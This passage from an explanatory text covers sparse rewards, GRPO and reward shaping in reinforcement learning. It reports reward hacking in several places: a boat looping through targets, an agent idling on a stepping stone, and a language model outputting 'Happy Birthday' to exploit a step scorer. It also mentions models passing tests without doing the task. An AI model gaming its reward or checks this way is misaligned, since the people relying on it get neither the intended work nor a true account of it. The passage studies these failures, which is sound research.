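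One common form of deliberate exploration adds a bonus for rarely visited states, which may change the goal. It also doesn't always work. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a target, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The bonus led to some progress on sliding and none on the other two.

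Another remedy is to start the learner closer to the goal. If someone sets the first 19 turns of the lock correctly, the learner has an even chance of opening it. Once it knows the last turn, it can start with 18 turns set, then 17, and so on, and learn the whole code in a few dozen tries. However, someone must already know how to get close. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed this help for the lifting task at first, so they recorded one state in which the gripper held the box and began half of the training runs there. They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table, which made those runs easier.

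### Relabelling failures as successes

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, a method that gets a learning signal from failed runs. If a puck misses the net to the right, the same shot would have scored in a net further to the right. The learner therefore stores each run twice, once with the original target and once with the place the puck reached as the target. The second copy counts as a success, and it is accurate training data because those movements do send the puck there.

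The policy takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about one goal can help with others. The method also needs a learning algorithm that can use runs in which the agent pursued a different goal, and a way to calculate the reward for any substitute goal.

The 2017 paper first tested this on a row of switches that the agent had to match to a target pattern by flipping one switch at a time. The agent lost a point at every step until it succeeded. With 40 switches there are more than a trillion patterns, so random flipping almost never finds the right one. A standard learner solved the task with up to 13 switches, and the same learner with relabelling solved it with 50. On the robot arm, the standard learner solved none of the three tasks, and relabelling solved all of them almost perfectly. The best version used several places the object reached later in the same run as substitute targets.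 On a real robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small errors added to the measured positions, it succeeded in all five.

These results are strong, but relabelling helps only when the agent knows what it is aiming for. The agent at the switches could see the target pattern, whereas the learner at the lock doesn't know the code. Relabelling would teach it only to enter whatever code someone requested, which wouldn't help it find the one that opens the lock.

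### Language models with pass-or-fail rewards

Developers now train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so this is an indicator reward, and it is sparse whenever the model rarely succeeds. (A model may also find ways to pass the tests without doing the task, which is a separate problem.)

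A widely used method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. If attempt i earns r_i and the group average is r̄, the attempt has an advantage of

A_i = r_i − r̄.

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, which some versions also divide by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, then without that division each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of failures adds nothing to the part of the update that depends on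 reward.

If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of G attempts is useless with probability (1 − p)^G + p^G:

| Chance that an attempt passes | Groups with no signal, 8 attempts | Groups with no signal, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

As with the lock, the reward does not distinguish between failures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts in which five hit the length limit and three produced programs with the same kind of flaw. GRPO learns nothing from them. The paper's method shows a teacher what the failures revealed, so the model can learn from the group even when every attempt fails.

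How much training effort this wastes depends on the model and the problems. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used 16 attempts per problem, all 16 failed in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. For a strong model on familiar material, the waste comes mostly from problems it solves on every attempt. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), Lu, Kumar and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b eight attempts at each of about 78,000 maths problems. The model had mixed results on only 12.2% of them, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and passed every attempt on the rest.

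Some of the failures had little to do with ability. On a harder subset of the problems, many of the model's attempts had reached the token limit before finishing. When Lu and colleagues raised the maximum response length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of these problems that the model always failed fell from 33.1% to 10.6%.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse at points in training where they had more groups in which every attempt failed, with a correlation of −0.86. A weaker model will also fail more often, so the correlation doesn't show that these groups caused the worse performance.

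### Training from almost no successes

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) gives better evidence that the starting success rate matters. In one experiment, the reward depended on whether a model's output contained a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. Size could explain that difference, but the experiment also changed the starting rate directly. A model learned quickly when it was first trained to produce the quotation more often, and failed completely when it was first trained to avoid it.

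It can be hard to tell from the reward whether a run will ever succeed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt failed. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that looked almost as bad but then succeeded. The model had to write programs in an invented language for sorting robots, and before training it solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts each. Pass-or-fail training alone failed, so the researchers gave partial credit for each test case passed for about 100 steps, then switched back to pass-or-fail. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then jumped, and the model eventually solved the whole set. The important difference between the two runs was that one had no successes and the other had very few, which is difficult to see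 on a graph of average reward.

Researchers disagree about whether adding easier problems helps. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model to find a path through star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. All four training methods they tried scored zero, including two that credit individual steps of an answer. One of these two has the model finish the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. If every attempt fails, both rates are 0 and the step gets no credit. But when half the training examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes each, the simplest of the four methods learned to solve the larger graphs too.

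The easier graphs helped only if they weren't too easy. When graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and give up, and when branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the designer didn't need to know in advance which sizes would help.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the opposite with competition maths. They selected 256 problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row. Training on these alone raised the success rate per attempt on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. Adding 256 easier problems cut the final figure to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 cut it to 2.2%. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which training improves what already earns reward, which can hinder progress elsewhere. Making the model's choice of words more random also failed to make more of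 the hard problems solvable, as did training it directly to succeed at least once in several attempts.

Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. First, all the graphs call for the same search procedure, whereas one maths problem may have little to do with another. In a small test with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that a closely related easy problem worked much better than an unrelated one. Second, the graph model learned nothing from hard graphs alone, so it had no progress to lose, whereas the maths model was already succeeding occasionally. A long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% will fail 128 times in a row 53% of the time.

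Hints leave the model fewer steps to find on its own, like the lock with some turns already set. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human solution on half of its hard training examples and left the other half unchanged. When tested without hints, the model succeeded on 15.5% of attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 42.5% of the problems, compared with 32.9% after training without hints. The hints also prevented most of the interference from easier problems. With 1,000 of them mixed in, the success rate was still 14.0%.

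The model seems to learn how to finish from a promising position, and then only has to reach a similar position on its own. When the researchers told it not to repeat or revisit the hint, it did better with hints but worse without them, which supports this explanation.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) finds that longer openings, given as hints, almost always raise the success rate p, so a designer can adjust their length to get a mixture of passes and failures. The average strength of the signal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01. In one run described in *AutoScaffold* (2026), 575 of 2,560 groups still contained only failures late in training, even with hints. Stronger hints had earlier produced at least one success on about 55–60% of such problems.

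Training a model to copy solutions is riskier. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to imitate complete human solutions to the hard problems, its success rate on them was only 2.0%. Cai and colleagues got good results with much less imitation. In each of three rounds, a teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and the model trained on those before returning to pass-or-fail rewards. The share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average across five models. Pass-or-fail training alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

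That last figure bears on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that trained models remain limited to what their base models could already do given enough attempts. Sun and colleagues provide a clear counterexample, since their model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving the whole set. But it needed partial credit to do so, and their run with only pass-or-fail reward failed. The sceptical conclusion therefore seems to hold for pass-or-fail training on problems the model never solves, but not for reinforcement learning in general.

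Partial credit also has drawbacks. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding individual steps improved a model faster per update but left it 14.3 points behind plain GRPO for the same number of generated tokens. Partial credit also changes what earns reward. When Sun and colleagues kept rewarding a model for each test case passed, its score soon levelled off, and fewer than one in 10,000 of its programs passed every test.

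## Intermediate rewards: which ones preserve the goal and which replace it

Sun and colleagues' partial credit for each test case passed is an intermediate reward, an extra reward for getting part of the way to a goal. Adding such rewards is called reward shaping, and it helps an agent that rarely reaches the goal learn which of its steps are useful. But a planning agent maximises its total reward, so if it can get more from the intermediate rewards than from the goal, it will pursue those instead.

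### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

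Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of squares with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a net reward of 1. With no time limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by doing this once more before it reaches the goal.

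OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a second well-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the score does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

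DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That describes the loop well, but OpenAI had not added the targets to help the agent learn. They were the game's own scoring system, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The boat could hit the targets repeatedly, and the score did not directly reward progress in the race. A better bonus would have fixed only the first problem.

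### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that cannot cause the bicycle's problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

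where γ is the same discount factor that applies to its other rewards. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and loses when it moves back down. The theorem is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The core of the proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. The discounted total of the bonuses is

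[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ... + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second term contains −γΦ(s₁). The same happens with every state between the first and the last, which leaves

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the run goes on forever, with γ below 1 and Φ bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero and the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since all policies start from the same state, their expected returns change by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal too.

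A loop of three states shows how this bonus differs from ones that look similar. An agent starts in A and can go from A to B and from B to C. From C it can return to A or go to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Let γ = 0.9 and let the potentials be 0 for A, 2 for B, 4 for C and 0 for the goal.

| Bonus | A to B | B to C | C to A | C to goal | Return from circling forever | Return from going to the goal |
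|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 for reaching B or C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14.02 | 4.61 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2.07 | 1.37 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.8 | 1.6 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0.81 |

The second row is the bicycle's reward, which gives a bonus for progress and no penalty for going back. The third row adds a penalty for going back, so the rewards around the loop sum to zero without discounting. But the agent discounts, and the penalty comes two steps after the first bonus, so one lap is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 4 = 0.56, and circling still has a higher return than going to the goal. Only the last row leaves the returns of both plans the same as with no bonus. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which uses potential-based rewards for language-model agents, therefore requires the bonus and the return to have the same discount.

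A single step around a loop, or even every step, can carry a positive bonus, so "loops earn no bonus" is too strong a summary of the theorem, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. If Φ is −10 in every state and γ is 0.9, each step gives a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. An agent that circles forever receives a discounted total of 10, but so does an agent that does anything else forever, so the bonus doesn't favour circling.

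Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the transitions or the original reward, a bonus that depends on the agent's transitions must have this form. The designer may also multiply all rewards by a positive number or add a constant to them, at least in the endless discounted runs that the theorem covers. Other bonuses can be harmless too, but the designer has to know enough about the world to tell. For example, a bonus for reaching B does no harm in a world where the agent can leave B only towards the goal.

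Many designers reward each milestone only once, which stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but does not guarantee that it will still choose the route most likely to reach the goal. Suppose one route reaches the goal with probability 0.9, and another always passes a key but then reaches the goal with probability only 0.6. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the key earns a one-off bonus of 0.5, the second route is worth 1.1 and the agent takes it. If holding the key instead had a potential of 0.5, the agent would lose that 0.5 at the end, whether or not it had reached the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) says that its own machine-generated rewards, which do not follow the potential form, also lack this guarantee, and adds that a bonus given at every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing.

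### How runs have to end

That repayment can be incomplete when a run ends after N steps, because the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't shrink away and depends on where the agent finished. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it chooses the state worth 0 for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

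Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. An earlier suggestion, to give no bonus on the final step, doesn't work because the states just before the end could differ in potential in the same way. With a final potential of zero, the last step cancels whatever the agent has built up, so the step from C to the goal has a bonus of −4 in the table. Although this penalizes the step that completes the task, the agent has already received the matching gains and would lose the same 4 by returning to A.

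Suppose every state before the goal has a potential of −10, and the goal is one step away and worth 1. If the goal also has a potential of −10, finishing earns 1 plus a bonus of 1, while staying out forever earns 10, so the agent never finishes. If the goal has a potential of 0, the bonus for the last step is 10 and finishing earns 11. Finishing then earns 1 more than staying out, as it did before the designer added the potential.

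Time limits count as endings too. If a run stops after 100 steps, the agent's final state needs a potential of zero for that run, although it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it earlier. An agent that runs out of time next to the goal therefore gets the same total reward as one that never moved.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires a guarantee that runs end. Klassen's version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state in which no further reward is available.

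### What a potential can teach

The bonus doesn't change how runs' total scores compare, but it gives the learner feedback earlier. In the example of the lock that opens after 20 correct turns, with no discounting, let Φ be 1 as long as every turn so far has been correct and 0 after the first mistake or when the run ends. Each correct turn before the last then has a bonus of 0, and the first wrong turn has an immediate bonus of −1. A learner that previously needed about a million tries could work out the code one turn at a time. A successful run also receives −1 when it ends, so it still scores exactly 1 more than a failed one.

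This potential is the best one available, because it equals the highest return the agent can still expect from each state. Klassen notes that with it the best attainable return becomes zero in every state, which makes learning easy because the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer would need to know the code already to write down this potential.

In practice designers have to estimate the potential. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen presents, an agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. A move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress, so a reasonable estimate of the remaining cost is the distance divided by 0.8, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. In a second experiment the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order,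 and the potential depends on how many it has collected.

A poor estimate does not change which policy is best, but it can still mislead a learner. If the potential is high in a dead-end street, the agent will be drawn there early on and may need many runs to learn that the gain never lasts. The theorem covers only the best policy, which a learner with limited time may not find. The bonus also does not fix flaws in the original reward, so a broom that earns 1 for a full cauldron will keep pouring with or without a bonus based on the water level.

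### A stepping stone that pays too well

Instead of rewarding changes in potential, a designer can reward the agent for being in a promising state. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a three-state model to show that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The agent spends most of its time in the first state, the common state, where it earns 0. The second state is a stepping stone, where it earns −1 per step. The third is the designer's real goal, where it earns a large reward M. The agent can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the stepping stone with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the stepping stone always takes it to the goal. After the goal, the agent always returns to the common state, so it can't stay at the goal and collect M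 repeatedly. The designer wants the highest average reward per step over an infinite run.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, an average of 0.186 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. A longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the general formula for this average as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

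Now suppose the designer sees the stepping stone as a sign of progress and gives it a reward of M/20 = 1 instead of the penalty of 1.

| Policy | True average reward | Average with the stepping stone at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the stepping stone and stay there | −1 | 1 |

A planning agent with the new reward goes to the stepping stone and never leaves. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. The goal still gives 20 and the stepping stone only 1, but the agent can get the 20 only once in about a hundred steps, while it can get the 1 at every step.

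A much smaller reward for the stepping stone could have the same effect. By a condition in the longer version, the agent stays whenever that reward is more than εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.198 here, or about 1% of the reward for the goal. Raising the reward for the goal does not help if the designer keeps the stepping stone's reward at one twentieth of it, because the agent then stays for every ε below 1/19, or about 5.3%, however large M is.

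Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing reward with value. The value of a state includes the reward the agent can expect later, so the stepping stone has a low reward but a high value. Relative to the common state, its value in this example is 18.6 and the goal's is 19.8. An intermediate reward of M/20 amounts to a blend of about 90% true reward and 10% value. The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses loose bounds, so for a 10% share it requires M above roughly 870, although the calculation above shows that 20 is enough.

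The same values, 18.6 and 19.8, would do no harm if they were used as potentials. Without discounting, the agent would gain 18.6 when it reached the stepping stone and another 1.2 when it reached the goal, then lose 19.8 when it returned to the common state. Staying on the stepping stone would earn nothing, because the potential would not change. The agent would still lose 1 per step, so it would move on.

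The same result can arise when the reward is learned instead of written by hand. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, assuming that people choose the one with the higher immediate reward. But people also think ahead. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, and the learner has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In the three-state model, the agent then stays on the stepping stone whenever M exceeds about 1.01.

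The failure is possible when an environment has both high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value states that it can visit often but that yield a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues see both in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for completing it only once. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, so it never moves on to the longer exercises that would cure the patient and end the sessions.

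The three-state example shows that a small error can be enough, but not how often real tasks have this structure. The theorem applies only to this example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real learned rewards. The result also depends on how much the agent discounts future reward. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, an agent on the stepping stone with γ = 0.9 would value staying there forever at 10 and moving on at more than 19, so it would leave. It would prefer to stay only if γ were above about 0.96, so this failure gets worse as agents plan further ahead.

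### Scoring the steps of a language model

Developers can give a language model intermediate rewards for its reasoning by training a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of an answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on competition-level maths in *Stop Summation* and found that the result depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

The usual method adds up the scores for each step. In an example from their training runs, a model wrote three steps of thinking about the problem, then six solution steps, some of them wrong. The process reward model correctly gave the wrong steps negative scores. Training on the sum then made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. Like the agent on the stepping stone, the model earned more from approaching a solution than from attempting one, so it learned to think about problems without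 solving them.

Cheng and colleagues instead used the lowest score in the answer, so that an extra good step cannot make up for a bad one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems and measured its average accuracy on five sets of test problems:

| Reward for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% |
| Correct final answer only | 48.3% |
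| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The run with summed scores collapsed after 25 training steps, and the 30% figure is from step 80. The figures for the three successful runs come from the best saved version of each model, which makes runs that later go wrong look better than they ended. With step scores, the model needed about 30% as many training steps as with final answers alone to reach the same accuracy on one test set. This saves updates but, as in Singh and colleagues' comparison, does not necessarily save generated tokens.

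Using the lowest score delayed the problem but didn't prevent it. At about step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to give answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Its rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores a pleasant first line highly with no information about whether a solution follows. Leaving out a step also never lowers the minimum, so the model has an incentive to skip steps that might score badly. The checks on a tenth of the problems reduced this behavior because an empty answer can't pass them.

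*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports less success with intermediate rewards. The researchers tried many designs on three sizes of model and two datasets. They split the reasoning into steps in several ways, and scored the steps with another language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of the designs gave a useful learning signal, and scores that seemed plausible for linear algebra were very different from those for logic.

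Neither a sum nor a minimum of step scores has the potential form, so Ng and colleagues' theorem applies to neither. *TACO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools, comes closer. It rewards a tool call by the change in an estimate of how well the attempt will turn out, which is a difference in potential with γ = 1. But it applies the reward through GRPO instead of adding it exactly at each step, and the estimate is approximate, so the paper uses the theorem to argue for the design without claiming a guarantee.

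An exact potential-based bonus doesn't help a training method that compares only the totals of whole attempts. All attempts at a problem start from the same prompt, so the bonus changes every total by the same constant. If eight attempts all fail, their totals remain equal and GRPO still learns nothing from them. Such a bonus can help only if the training method gives each step credit for what happens after it. A bonus that does give the eight failures different totals ranks some above others, so the designer has to check that a model can't score well by failing in the preferred way.

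## What the reward leaves out

A potential-based bonus preserves the original goal, including its omissions. An indicator reward divides outcomes into successes and failures, and treats all successes equally. Suppose the box robot earns 1 for getting a box into the bin, and a vase stands on the direct route. The robot can go round the vase or straight through it. Success earns 1 on either route, so if both routes succeed with probability 0.9, the robot has no reason to prefer one over the other.

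Exact ties are rare, and a tiny difference in probability or speed breaks them. If the direct route has one fewer turn and succeeds with probability 0.901 instead of 0.9, the robot breaks the vase. If both routes succeed with probability 0.9 but the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour takes 12, then at γ = 0.99 the routes are worth 0.814 and 0.798, and the robot again breaks the vase. The owner would weigh the gain against the price of the vase, but the robot's reward has no term for the vase, so the robot would make the same choice however valuable the object in its way was.

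All failures also earn the same reward, 0. Suppose the only plan with any chance of success works once in a thousand tries and otherwise burns the house down. The robot prefers this plan to giving up, because the plan might succeed and burning the house down earns no less than giving up.

A better planner can do more damage with the same reward. Suppose only 1% of the plans that could get the box into the bin are harmless, and harm is unrelated to how reliably a plan works. The most reliable plan then has a 1% chance of being harmless. A simple robot that knows only two ordinary routes may never find the harmful plans.

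The designer could give the reward only if the box is in the bin and the vase is intact. That protects the vase, but the robot has no reason to be careful after breaking it. The same problem arises with any reward that a single mistake cancels. The designer would also have to think of everything else the robot might break.

### Variables the reward doesn't mention

Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook with the vacuum cleaner, has argued more generally that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result can be very bad. This happens because the system can often improve the variables in its objective by sacrificing the others. A vase in another room is safe because breaking it gains the robot nothing, but money, space and time are useful for almost any goal.

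*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer writes a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. A robot then raises the proxy reward as far as it can.

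The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy reward leaves out is at its minimum. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state could not be final.

Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designer rewards only those two. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 units each, the other two start at 6.4 each, and none of the four can fall below zero.

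| Situation | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Reward revenue and engagement, stop when all four are equal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Reward revenue and engagement, never stop | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Reward revenue and engagement, hold the other two fixed | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
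| Reward all four, with ten times the weight on revenue | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.8 |

At first the incomplete reward works well, and the true total rises from 18.8 to its maximum of 20. The total falls only when the system continues past that point. A designer who judged the reward by its early results would conclude that it was good.

How far the total can fall depends on the attributes' floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers worlds where changing the state far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each attribute has diminishing returns. In such a world, for any level of utility, however low, the robot ends up at or below that level if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The floor in the table is zero, which limits how far the total can fall.

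The theorems assume a proxy reward that always rises with more of the attributes it includes. An indicator reward doesn't, since a full cauldron is worth 1 however much water the broom has in reserve. But the broom maximises the probability of a full cauldron, and if more resources always raise that probability, even slightly, then the probability behaves like such a proxy reward. If the probability stops rising, the broom has no further incentive to gain resources at the expense of attributes the reward leaves out.

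The table also illustrates Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. Holding the unmentioned attributes fixed prevents the loss, but here it also prevents any gain, because all the resources are already in use. It would also be hard in practice, since the designer would have to stop the robot from affecting a long and partly unknown list of things. The other remedy is to keep revising the reward. A reward for the attributes that currently matter most is guaranteed to help near the starting point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. The designer then has to stop the robot or change the reward before the robot goes too far, so the robot must work slowly enough for people to react.

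### Small errors in a complete list

The last row of the table has the lowest total, although its reward includes everything the designer cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports the philosopher Sven Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxy rewards that leave attributes out. The paper therefore studies proxy rewards that include every attribute but weigh them differently. Such a reward always leads to a state in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Any state of this kind, however little people like it, is the best one under some set of preferences over the same attributes. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but still buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up satisfaction entirely.

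A proxy reward can lead to the worst possible result even if it is wrong about only one state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy reward that assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1 makes the agent crash the trains, because the crash now has the highest reward.

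When an aim has many perfect outcomes, a proxy reward must contain more errors to guarantee the worst result. Suppose there are 1,000 states, people value 300 of them at the maximum of 1, and they give the rest at least two different values. Cross and colleagues prove that the proxy must then be wrong about at least 301 states. Indicator rewards often have large goal sets, but a single error can still make a terrible result possible, because the proof only covers results that are guaranteed however the agent breaks ties. If a proxy reward correctly gives 1 to the 300 perfect states and wrongly gives 1 to a terrible one, the agent might choose any of the 301. A planning agent will choose the terrible state if it is slightly easier to reach.

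Cross and colleagues prove that, when states vary continuously, a proxy reward can match the true reward arbitrarily closely on average and still lead to the worst result. They construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike at the worst state. They note that this shows only that such rewards exist, and that such a spike is not a natural mistake.

### How much information a safe reward needs

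*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) estimates how much a designer would have to communicate to avoid such mistakes. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, as an indicator reward does. In its model, the designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then learns this perfectly and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward.

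In the simplest case, each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability p, independently of the others. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, judged before anyone knows the details of the environment. Here every outcome has the same attainability, a. The designer wants the agent's outcome to be safe with probability at least v.

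Random behaviour can be much safer than this suggests. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which will probably fall over and do no further harm. A superintelligent robot with a random goal, by contrast, would rearrange the world to suit that goal. So p can be tiny even if an agent that does nothing useful is usually safe.

We can derive the lower bound by picturing attainability in terms of piles of outcomes. Suppose L = 1/a is a whole number. We deal all the outcomes at random into L piles, then choose one pile at random and make only its outcomes attainable. Each outcome is then attainable with probability 1/L = a, as required.

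The agent takes the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable pile. But the designer had to fix the reward without knowing which pile that would be, so the reward has to pick out a good favourite in every pile. If it contained no information about what is safe, each favourite would be safe with probability p. Raising that probability to v takes at least

d(v, p) = v log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))

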